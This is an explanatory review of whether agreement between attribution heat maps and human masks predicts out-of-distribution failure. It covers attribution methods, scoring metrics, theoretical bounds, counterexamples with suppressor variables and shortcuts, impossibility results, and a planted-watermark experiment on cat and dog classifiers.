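# Do attribution-based agreement scores predict out-of-distribution failure?

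## What an agreement score measures and what it is asked to predict

An attribution method gives each part of an input, such as a pixel, an image region or a word, a number that estimates how much it affected a machine-learning model's prediction. People can usually mark which parts ought to matter, and an agreement score is a single number that measures how closely the attribution matches their marks. Developers hope this score predicts how the model will perform on data unlike its training data, because they often cannot measure that before release. If a chest X-ray classifier's attribution falls on the diseased part of the lung, the classifier has presumably learned something about disease and should keep working at another hospital. If the attribution falls on the corner of the film, the classifier seems likely to have trouble at other hospitals.

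Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball and recorded, for each position, the probability that an image classifier gave to the correct breed. The classifier's answer stayed "pomeranian" for most positions. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability dropped sharply and, with the ball still in view, the answer became "tennis ball". Plotting the drop at every position gives a heat map that is hottest over the face. A person outlining the part that makes this a picture of a Pomeranian would draw round the dog. Such an outline is called a human mask, and the equivalent for text, where people mark words, is usually called a rationale.

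### How attribution methods work

Researchers call the grey-square procedure occlusion. It is easy to understand and requires many runs of the model, but no access to its internals. However, a photograph with a grey square over part of it may resemble nothing in the training data, so the probability can fall because the picture looks strange rather than because the hidden part mattered.

Input gradients avoid the hole by using derivatives. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the score S for a class by a linear function near a given image. The function's weights are the derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ, one for each pixel value xᵢ, and the size of each derivative is used as the pixel's importance. One backward pass through the network computes them all. A large derivative means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot, but not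 necessarily that the pixel contributed a lot to the score.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed the gap with a model of one variable. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the output is 1, entirely because of x, yet the slope there is zero and so is the gradient attribution. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for absence (a black image, for example), moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

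IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the toy model, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so x receives an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Grad-CAM works further inside an image network, at its last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. In the networks the paper describes, the resulting map was only 14 × 14 cells. Comparing it with a pixel-level mask requires stretching it to the size of the image, which leaves its edges soft.

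LIME and the general version of SHAP treat the model as a black box. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, in which the user splits the input into words or patches of similar pixels and switches random subsets of them off. The user then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original, and its coefficients are the attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and five other methods share this additive form, and that only one solution of this form meets a few reasonable conditions. One condition is that if a model changes so that a part contributes more, the part's attribution must not fall. The solution is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which is the average effect of switching a part on, taken over every order in which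 the parts could be switched on. Attributions of this kind are called SHAP values.

The uniqueness holds only for a given value function, which is a rule for what counts as the model's output when some parts are missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of value function affects the result.

Attribution methods can disagree even about a trivial model. Sundararajan and colleagues consider one that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it evenly, and the researchers concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". If a person's mask marks only the first input as relevant, 100% of the attribution for the same prediction falls inside the mask with integrated gradients, but only 50% with Shapley values.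 An agreement score therefore depends on the attribution method and the mask as well as the model.

### From a heat map to a number

The most common score for images is intersection over union, or IoU. Let M be the set of pixels in the human mask and A the set of pixels with the highest attribution. Then

IoU = |A ∩ M| / |A ∪ M|

which is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Somebody must decide how many pixels count as "highest". Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, took as many as the mask contains, which is a sensible default.

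Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the mask covers 20 of them. Of the 20 pixels with the highest attribution, 12 lie in the mask. The two sets together cover 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 pixels, so the IoU is 12/28 = 0.43. Whether that is good depends on the IoU expected by chance. Twenty random pixels would share about 4 with the mask, for an IoU of 4/36 = 0.11, so 0.43 is well above chance. The chance level rises with the size of the mask. If the mask covered 50 pixels, 50 random pixels would share about 25 with it and score 25/75 = 0.33. If it covered 5, 5 random pixels would score under 0.03. An IoU of 0.35 is therefore barely above chance for the 50-pixel mask but far above it for the 5-pixel mask.

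Viviano and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on two chest X-ray tasks. Input gradients reached a mean IoU of 0.48 for an enlarged heart, where the mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, and 0.17 for pneumonia, where the masks were boxes drawn around the affected areas. Part of this gap is probably due to mask size, so the higher score doesn't establish that the first classifier relied on more relevant parts of the image.

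A second score is the share of attribution that falls inside the mask. It divides the sum of |aᵢ| over the pixels in M by the sum over all pixels, where aᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. It needs no cut-off, but its chance value is the fraction of the image that the mask covers. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the average attribution inside a marked area by the average over the whole image, so that an even spread gives 1. If a mask over 20% of the image holds 45% of the attribution, the ratio is 0.45/0.20 = 2.25.

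Rank correlation suits cases where people grade parts by importance and do not just mark them in or out. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, use Spearman's coefficient on the objects in a picture. With n objects and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between object i's rank in the human ordering and its rank in the model's. If a person ranks five objects 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model's attribution ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Chance gives 0, whatever the number of objects. The price is that magnitudes vanish: a model with nearly all its attribution on one object can get the same ρ as a model that spreads it almost evenly. There is also a cruder test, the pointing game, which counts a hit when the single hottest point of the map lies on the right object. A map can win that game every time and still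 have a poor IoU.

### Shift, spurious features and the worst group

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data. Distribution shift is a change in the statistics of the data between training and use, such as different camera settings or a different mix of patients. Accuracy on the changed data is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Agreement scores look best suited to catching shifts that involve a spurious feature, which is one that correlates with the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. A model that relies on a spurious feature has learned a shortcut.

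In photographs, waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land, so a classifier can do well by recognising the background. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey, defines a group as a combination of a class label and a spurious attribute. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds therefore make four groups. The numbers below are invented.

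| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 450 | 432 | 96% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Landbird on land | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 35 | 70% |

Overall, the classifier gets 928 of 1,000 images right, or 93%. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest figure in the last column, is 40%. At a new site where the four groups are equally common, overall accuracy would fall to 76% even if accuracy within each group stayed the same. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy under the least favourable mix of the four groups, so researchers often use it as a stand-in for OOD accuracy.

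The 93% is what a developer would normally see. Test sets usually come from the same collection as the training set and share its accidental correlations, so average accuracy overstates how well a model generalises. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes this point about validation and test splits generally. Computing the table would expose the problem, but only if someone had already suspected the background and labelled every test image for it. Agreement scores are appealing largely because they require only a mask of the bird, and nobody has to guess in advance what the model might be using instead of the bird.

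### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they consider it dangerous to confuse them.

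An agreement score measures plausibility. Suppose an "attribution method" ignored the model and simply ran a bird detector, highlighting any bird it found. Its IoU with the human mask would be excellent whether the classifier used the bird or only the water, so the score would be useless as a warning of out-of-distribution failure. Real methods are not that bad, but anyone who infers robustness from an agreement score has to assume that the heat map is at least roughly faithful to the model.

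Ying and colleagues measure faithfulness with two standard tests that need no human mask. The sufficiency test keeps only the parts of the input with the highest attribution, replaces the rest with a filler and measures how much confidence the model loses in its original answer. A small loss is good. The comprehensiveness test replaces the top parts instead, so a large loss is good. If confidence is 0.90 on the full input, 0.85 with only the top parts and 0.30 without them, the losses are 0.05 and 0.60, and the attribution has probably found what the model was using. Both tests have the same problem as the grey square, because the filler itself may disrupt the model's prediction.

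A low agreement score is also ambiguous because it can have several causes. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss measuring the share of attribution inside a hand-drawn box and give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where integrated gradients also highlights the leaf. The classifier may rely on context that will be missing elsewhere. Or the leaf may be fair evidence that a too-tight box excluded, or the attribution method may be wrong about a model that has no fault. They could not think of an empirical test that separated faults in the model from faults in the attribution method, or either of those from artefacts of altering the input, so they turned to axioms.

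### Where the idea came from

The best-known example is an image classifier with excellent test accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photograph collection. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined it using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model and divides it among the pixels. On certain horse pictures, the resulting heat map highlighted a small source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse images had one. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the collection came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and horse pictures in particular often had a copyright watermark. For a neural network that was also accurate on the same task, the attribution was on the horse and rider.

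The researchers then edited pictures to test whether the classifiers relied on the tag. When they cut it out of horse pictures, the first classifier's decision weakened markedly, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the first classifier's answer switched from car to horse. The heat map had highlighted the tag, but the edits proved that the first classifier relied on it. This distinction matters because Clark and colleagues have since questioned whether a highlighted watermark reveals reliance at all.

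Ribeiro and colleagues had already made a similar argument for text. Their classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME attributed its predictions to message-header words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. They also reported that non-experts with LIME explanations could pick which of two classifiers would generalise better in the real world. In both cases, a person looked at explanations and spotted something absurd. An agreement score is instead averaged over thousands of inputs, and the success of human inspection does not guarantee that the score will succeed too.

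The phrase "right for the right reasons" entered this literature with the title of a paper by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017). They call a model accurate if its predictions are mostly correct. To be right for the right reasons, it must have learned decision rules that generalize well to new cases and fit what experts know about the subject. The disputed question is how far agreement with experts can stand in for accuracy on new cases.

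In their main image example, the two conditions seem inseparable. Decoy MNIST adds a small grey patch to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The patch's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. A network with 96% test accuracy on the plain digits scored only 55% on this version, despite 99.6% on its training data. Attribution highlighted the patch, and adding a training penalty on gradients there restored accuracy to the plain-digit level. Later authors broadened the term "right-for-the-right-reasons metric" to cover any measure of reliance on the relevant features, including several that don't use attribution. Ying and colleagues, for example, hide or swap the unimportant regions of an image and check whether the model's answer stays the same.

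### The claim in three forms, and two hurdles

People who say that agreement predicts OOD performance may mean any of the following.

- Across models: among several trained models, the ones with higher agreement scores will have higher OOD accuracy. This is the form a developer needs when choosing which model to release.
- Across training changes to one model: if a change in training raises the agreement score, it will raise OOD accuracy too. Explanation regularisation, which means training with an added penalty when attribution departs from the human mask, rests on this.
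- Across single inputs: a model's prediction is more likely to be correct on inputs where its attribution matches the mask. A doctor deciding whether to trust one reading would rely on it.

Ribeiro and colleagues drew a related distinction between trusting a prediction and trusting a model. Suppose a set of bird classifiers all struggle with photographs taken in fog, and their attributions scatter on those photographs. Within each classifier, low agreement then accompanies errors. But the classifiers may all have the same average score, which then cannot help anyone choose between them. The training form can also hold or fail independently of the other two. A penalty might improve OOD accuracy through a side effect, such as making the model less sensitive to small changes, while the agreement score rises only because the penalty targets it directly. Viviano and colleagues tested the training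 form by checking whether changes in training that improved generalisation also moved attribution toward the mask.

Whatever its form, a score must correlate with OOD accuracy (or, for single inputs, with being correct) to be useful in practice. It must also add information beyond what easier measurements provide, especially ID accuracy, which every developer already has. This second requirement is easy to overlook. More data or longer training can give a model higher test accuracy, tidier attributions and higher accuracy under shift all at once, so a score can correlate with OOD accuracy without adding anything to ID accuracy.

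Partial correlation is the standard tool for checking. Let a be the correlation between score and OOD accuracy across a set of models, b the correlation between score and ID accuracy, and c the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. The correlation between score and OOD accuracy with ID accuracy held fixed is

(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Suppose a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = 0.86. These values are invented, but the last is realistic, since Ying and colleagues found 0.863 for one set of models that answer questions about images. From ID accuracy alone, we would expect a correlation of 0.6 × 0.86 = 0.516, slightly more than the 0.5 we assumed. The partial correlation is −0.016/0.408, or about −0.04. The score therefore adds almost nothing for a developer who already knows the ID accuracy, even though a correlation of 0.5 would look respectable in a paper.

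A score with a weaker raw correlation with OOD accuracy can add far more to what ID accuracy already predicts. If c is still 0.86 and another score correlates only 0.3 with OOD accuracy and not at all with ID accuracy, its partial correlation is 0.3/0.51, or about 0.59, because none of its information overlaps with ID accuracy. Small studies, however, are weak evidence either way. With fifty models, a partial correlation of −0.04 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.32 to 0.24, so the study could easily miss a modest real contribution.

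How much an agreement score must add to ID accuracy also depends on the choice of models. If all the candidates have nearly identical ID accuracy, there is little to control for, and almost all of any correlation between the score and OOD accuracy counts as added predictive value. If a shortcut raises ID accuracy but lowers accuracy everywhere else, as a decoy like the grey patch can, models with higher ID accuracy may even have lower OOD accuracy. An agreement score has its best chance of being useful under these conditions, which a researcher can create by planting the shortcut. A developer comparing models trained on ordinary data usually does not know whether they hold.

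## When agreement should imply robustness in theory

The best theoretical argument for agreement scores starts from a classifier whose output does not depend on the background. If a waterbird moves from a lake to a car park, the output stays the same, so the classifier cannot lose accuracy just because birds at a new site stand in different places. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a mathematical bound in *From Attribution to Action* and used the bound to motivate ALIGN, which trains an image classifier alongside a second network that learns masks for the classifier to follow.

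### The ALIGN bound

Hong and colleagues split each input x into an object, M ⊙ x, and a background, (1 − M) ⊙ x, where M is a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The model is trained on data from a source domain S and later has to work in a target domain T.

They assume that a given object has the same probability of each label in both domains. Labels y and outputs f(x) lie between −1 and 1, and the average of y² is the same in S and T. Their bound on the change in mean squared error is then

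|change in error| ≤ 4 × |E_T[f(x)] − E_S[f(x)]|

where E_S and E_T are averages over the two domains. If the model's gradient on the background is near zero, they argue, its outputs barely move when the background changes, and the right-hand side is small.

The proof expands the squared error into terms in f(x)², yf(x) and y², then wrongly assumes that the averages of f(x)² and yf(x) cannot change much unless the average of f(x) does. Suppose the labels −1 and 1 are equally common and a model copies a background feature that equals y in S and −y in T. Its average output is 0 in both domains, so the bound implies that the error does not change, but the error rises from 0 in S to 4 in T, the largest value possible.

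The conclusion does follow if we make the slightly stronger assumption that objects and labels have the same joint distribution in both domains, so that only the backgrounds differ. We can then pair each source input x_S with a target input x_T that has the same object and label.

1. Within a pair, the squared error changes by (f(x_T) − f(x_S)) × (f(x_T) + f(x_S) − 2y).
2. The second factor lies between −4 and 4, so the change is at most 4|f(x_T) − f(x_S)|.
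3. The difference f(x_T) − f(x_S) is what the background gradient adds up to along the straight line from x_S to x_T. If the length of that gradient never exceeds κ on the line, the difference is at most κ‖x_T − x_S‖.
4. Averaging over pairs gives |change in error| ≤ 4κ × E‖x_T − x_S‖.

With κ = 0.01 and an average distance of 2, the error can change by at most 0.08, so a model with an error of 0.05 in S has an error of at most 0.13 in T. If the model classifies by the sign of its output, every wrong answer has a squared error of at least 1, so the model gets at most 13% of inputs wrong in T.

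For real images, κ has to be tiny. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the size Hong and colleagues used, has 150,528 input values. If the background covers 80% of them and the values, scaled from 0 to 1, typically differ by 0.3, the distance between two backgrounds is about 104. Keeping the change in error below 0.04 then requires κ below about 0.0001.

Agreement scores do not measure κ, because they are mostly relative and the bound depends on the absolute size of the background gradient. A model with a gradient of 1.9 on the object and 0.1 on the background has 95% of its attribution inside the mask. A model with a gradient of 0.01 on both has only 50% inside, but it is ten times less sensitive to the background. ID accuracy still matters, because the bound limits only the *change* in error. A model that outputs 0 for every image satisfies the bound perfectly but is useless.

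Hong and colleagues also compare a model that uses the whole object with one that uses only part of it. The best predictor based on part of the object cannot have lower ID error than the best one based on all of it, and has higher error if the missing part carries extra information. But the bound applies to both models because neither uses the background. A classifier that uses only the beak could therefore have a low IoU with an outline of the whole bird and still be robust to new backgrounds.

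### The guarantee for EGAT

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, offer two further results. Their method, EGAT, combines guidance on explanations with adversarial training, in which the model trains on inputs altered slightly in whatever way hurts it most. One result is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, meaning a limit on the expected loss that holds with high probability over the draw of the training data:

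R ≤ R̂ + O( ((κ_f + κ_Φ)√d + log(1/δ)) / √n )

R is the expected loss on new data, and R̂ is the average loss on n training examples. d is the number of input values, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. κ_f and κ_Φ limit how fast the output and the explanation can change with the input. The loss counts a misclassification under the worst small perturbation, plus a penalty for how far the explanation moves.

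This guarantee has little to do with agreement because it doesn't involve the mask. A model whose explanation consistently falls on the background does as well under it as one whose explanation falls on the object. The guarantee also applies only to new data from the training distribution. Its proof sketch treats the number of misclassifications as changing gradually with the input, when it jumps at the decision boundary. With d = 150,528 and 15,000 training images, √(d/n) is about 3.2, so the bound is probably above any possible error rate unless the κ constants are well below 1.

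Chen and colleagues' other result, a lemma about changed backgrounds, is much more relevant. It assumes that object and background are separate parts of the input, that the object alone determines the label, and that the model's gradient changes at a rate of at most κ_Φ. Let g be the size of the background gradient at a training input and D the distance to a new background. After moving a distance s, the gradient can be no larger than g + κ_Φs. Adding this up from 0 to D gives

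‖f(x_T) − f(x_S)‖ ≤ gD + (κ_Φ/2)D²

Unlike the argument for ALIGN, this argument requires the gradient only at the training input, where developers usually compute attributions. However, its bound includes a term that grows with the square of the distance from that input. If g = 0 and κ_Φ = 0.1, the output can move by at most 0.05 at a distance of 1. At a distance of 10 the limit is 5, which doesn't restrict a probability, since a probability can change by at most 1.

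The step from this lemma to EGAT is weaker than the lemma. The proof takes the explanation to be the raw gradient, but EGAT uses Grad-CAM, and it replaces the human mask with a greyscale copy of the image. In common networks built from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the gradient jumps, so there is no finite κ_Φ. Chen and colleagues conclude that EGAT models change provably less under shift than ordinary adversarially trained ones. However, they do not prove that EGAT training lowers g or κ_Φ, and a model with a lower upper bound on its change does not necessarily change less. Both teams report accuracy gains on shifted image collections, but these gains have to be judged as evidence without support from the proof.

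### Low agreement with full robustness

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich et al., 2023) studies a classifier with two inputs. The label y equals a signal z, which is −1 or 1. The first input is x₁ = z + d, where d is noise, and the second is x₂ = d. On its own, x₂ carries no information about y, so a person would mark only x₁ as relevant. But x₁ − x₂ = z, so a model that subtracts x₂ from x₁ is always right. A suppressor variable is an input like x₂ that is uninformative about the label on its own but lets a model cancel noise in another input.

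The gradient of x₁ − x₂ is (1, −1), so half of it falls outside the mask. A model that uses x₁ alone has its entire gradient inside the mask. If d is −0.5 or 0.5 at the training site, both models classify every case there correctly by the sign of their output. At a new site, d is −3 or 3. The subtracting model is still always right, but the sign of x₁ now follows d, so the x₁ model's accuracy falls to 50% despite its perfect agreement score.

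The subtracting model is robust to any shift in d as long as both inputs share the same disturbance. If the disturbance in x₁ stays at ±0.5 but x₂ starts recording unrelated noise of ±3, the subtracting model's accuracy falls to 50%, while a model that uses only x₁ stays at 100%.

Something similar could happen in photographs. Clark and colleagues describe a watermark that lies over part of the object. A good model might use the part of the watermark over plain background to remove the watermark's effect on the object. Experts often do not expect suppressors to matter, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes, so their masks will tend to leave them out.

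Other popular attribution methods have the same problem. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more realistic version in which the noise in the two inputs is correlated but not identical. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the best possible classifier has about half its gradient on x₂. Integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all assign x₂ some importance. So do faithfulness tests that remove or shuffle an input and measure the loss in performance, which means they cannot distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut.

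A few methods give x₂ zero attribution in x₁ − x₂. One of them, the pattern method, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the example above, it puts 100% of the attribution inside the mask for x₁ − x₂ and 83% for the model that uses x₁ alone, which ranks the two models correctly for a shift in d. However, the second model scores lower because the method credits x₂, which that model ignores. The method would also credit water in a perfect bird classifier, because the classifier's output covaries with water in the training photographs even if it never uses the water.

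### Full agreement with failure

A mask marks regions of an image, and one region can contain both a good feature and a spurious one. For example, a chest X-ray classifier's attribution might lie entirely on the lesion area. From those pixels it can compute s, which is 1 if the shape looks diseased and −1 if not, and t, which is 1 if the contrast is high and −1 if not. Half the patients are ill, and s matches the diagnosis 80% of the time at every hospital. At the training hospital, most ill patients are sent to one scanner that produces high-contrast images, so t matches the diagnosis 90% of the time. The errors in s and t are independent there.

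A model that outputs s + 2t always follows the contrast. It is right 90% of the time at the training hospital, the best any rule based on s and t can do there, but only 50% of the time at a hospital where contrast is unrelated to illness. A model that outputs 2s + b, where b is a background film marker that is also 1 or −1, has a third of its gradient on the marker (counting s, t and b as the inputs). Its prediction still always follows the shape, because 2s outweighs b, so it is right 80% of the time at both hospitals.

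| Model | Gradient inside mask | Accuracy at training site | Accuracy at new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| x₁ − x₂ | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| s + 2t | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| 2s + b | 67% | 80% | 80% |

The X-ray example violates the assumption that an object has the same label probabilities everywhere. Among patients whose lesion area has a healthy shape and high contrast, 69% are ill at the training hospital and 20% at the new one. The mask includes the contrast in the "object", so no agreement score based on that mask can separate contrast from shape. Texture on an animal's body raises the same problem. In the X-ray example, ID accuracy is also higher for the model that does worse at the new hospital, so a developer who checked both accuracy and agreement would choose that model with more confidence.

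### What local gradients miss

Even with an ideal mask, a gradient describes the model only near the input where it is computed. It can therefore miss a shortcut where the model's output is flat, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' toy model. For example, a model might add min(b, 1) to its score, where b is the strength of a watermark. If b = 2 in every test image, all the gradient can lie on the object, yet the score falls by 1 when the watermark is missing. Integrated gradients with a baseline of b = 0 would detect this shortcut.

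Both methods can miss interactions between features. Consider the model s − 3b₁b₂, where s is a correct object feature equal to ±1 and b₁ and b₂ are background features, such as a text label and a dark border. If b₁ and b₂ are 0 in every tested image, the background gradient is zero, and adding only the label or only the border doesn't change the output. At a site where both equal 1, the output for s = 1 drops from 1 to −2, so the model gives the wrong answer.

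Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, produced a similar gap by ordinary training. They fitted a small neural network to two-dimensional data and penalised its gradient on the irrelevant coordinate at each training point. The decision boundary was almost vertical near every training point but curved in between, so changing the irrelevant coordinate could still change the prediction. Adding a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights, which smooths the whole function, straightened the boundary. They also proved, for a standard statistical model of smooth functions (a Gaussian process), that zero gradients at the training points leave some dependence on the irrelevant feature unless the function is very smooth. Smoothing that much can reduce accuracy.

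Their paper also contains an example in which a score hides reliance spread thinly over many inputs. The example was meant as a warning about training with random noise on the irrelevant inputs. There are D irrelevant inputs that all equal y in training, and one relevant input that equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. After training, each irrelevant input has weight 1/(D + K) and the relevant one has K/(D + K). With D = 100 and K = 10, these are 0.009 and 0.091. The relevant input has ten times the weight of any other, so the model wins the pointing game and gets a perfect IoU for a one-input mask. But the irrelevant inputs together hold 91% of the weight, and if they switch sign at a new site, so do the predictions. Measuring the share of attribution inside the mask, which is only 9%, would have revealed the problem.

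### Impossibility results

Several theorems show that the problem in these examples extends beyond any one method. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) contains the best known, which covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear means that the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires the set of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, inferring a model's behaviour from its attributions can be no better than random guessing, even for identifying spurious features.

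A model with one background input b shows why. Let the baseline be b = 0 and the tested value b = 1, and suppose the output is 0 at both. Any complete method must then give b an attribution of 0. This holds both for a model that outputs 0 everywhere and for one that outputs 5 at b = 2. A rule based only on this attribution must therefore accept both models or reject both, even though only the first ignores b. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, since a model can be a sum of such one-input functions.

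This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that the networks people train behave so wildly between the tested points. It also leaves out raw gradients, which are not complete and correctly describe the effect of a small enough change. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating the question concretely and answering it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For a suspected background shortcut, that would mean swapping backgrounds.

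In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some ways the model could label other inputs, beyond what the prediction alone rules out. They show that this depends on what is already known about the model. For tabular data, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its gradients and curvature are known to be low. SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so averaging a score over thousands of inputs does not avoid them. The curvature condition is essentially the κ_Φ in EGAT's lemma, which makes it more credible that smoothness is the missing assumption.

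Being informative in this sense is a weak requirement, and attribution can still fail on simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions when one group of features is correlated. Scores for whole groups of features can represent these functions.

Attributions to correlated features can also change when a model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if equally good models rank two such features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (meaning that it ranks every pair). If one of the two features is inside the mask and the other is in the background, the agreement score can change with the random seed. That need not be a flaw when choosing between models, because the runs that rely on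 the background may be the fragile ones. Averaging attributions over about 25 runs, as Caraker and colleagues recommend, gives a stable result for the training recipe but removes this difference between runs.

### Conditions for the link to hold

Low agreement is a reliable warning only if the background was informative about the label in training, its relation to the label changes at the new site, and the model leans on it enough to change answers. The suppressor fails the first of these requirements and the film marker fails the last. High agreement guarantees that a model keeps most of its accuracy if all of the following are true:

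- **Only the background shifts.** Marked regions and labels have the same joint distribution at both sites. This excludes shortcuts inside the mask, and also new kinds of object.
- **The score captures the total size of the background gradient.** A high share inside the mask is not enough if all the gradients are large, and neither is a correct hottest point.
- **The background gradient stays small all the way to the new backgrounds.** Developers must either measure it there or have a limit on the model's curvature.
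- **The new backgrounds are not too far away.** The gradient multiplied by the distance, plus any curvature term, must be small compared with the change in output that would flip an answer.
- **The model is accurate to begin with.** The bounds limit how much accuracy it can lose, so they guarantee good OOD accuracy only when ID accuracy is good.

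## Experiments with planted cues

An agreement score can warn of failure only if it changes when a model relies on a shortcut. This is hard to check with ordinary data, because nobody knows for certain what the model has learned. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut by adding a mark to most training images of one class. They confirm that the model relies on the mark, then check whether the attribution shifts.

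### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In February 2026, Clark and colleagues published the experiment that bears most directly on agreement scores. They collected 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs and added a translucent watermark, a logo with some text, to the upper part of some of them, covering 12% of the pixels. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped predict the label. In the balanced version, half of each class had it, which made it uninformative. A third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starts.

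The confounded networks learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than it gives a random cat, which is 50% for guessing. The confounded networks reached 92.3% on new confounded images, but only 79.0% on balanced images and 86.3% on images without watermarks. The balanced networks scored between 88.6% and 89.2% on all three sets. A useful warning score should therefore distinguish the confounded networks from the balanced ones.

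The team made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods. These were integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation to SHAP values), deconvolution (an older relative of the input gradient) and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. Their measure was the ratio of the average attribution on the watermarked area to the average over the whole image, which is 1 for an even spread. They compared several hypotheses:

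- **Informativeness.** Attribution follows what the network learned about the label. The ratio should be high for confounded networks and low for the others.
- **Suppression.** Balanced networks should also have a high ratio, because they may use the watermark as a suppressor.
- **Novelty.** The ratio should be high only for networks that never saw a watermark in training.
- **Salience.** The ratio should be high whenever a watermark is visible, whatever the training data.

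Salience fitted best. The table gives the ratio on watermarked images for two of the methods, averaged over cats and dogs. Without the watermark, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.24 for every method and kind of network.

| Training data | AUROC on balanced images | Ratio, integrated gradients | Ratio, LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 79.0% | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Balanced | 88.6% | 1.68 | 1.70 |
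| No watermarks | 87.1% | 2.38 | 3.03 |

A developer who treated a high ratio as a warning would reject the networks trained without watermarks, which are nearly as robust as the balanced ones. An agreement score would probably lead to the same mistake. With integrated gradients, the watermarked area receives about 22% of the attribution in the confounded networks, 20% in the balanced ones and 29% in those trained without watermarks. If the watermark lies outside a mask of the animal, all of that attribution lowers the network's agreement score.

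Clark and colleagues also calculated R², the share of variation in the ratio that each factor explains. Whether the test image had a watermark explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2% or 3%. Watermarks in random positions gave similar results.

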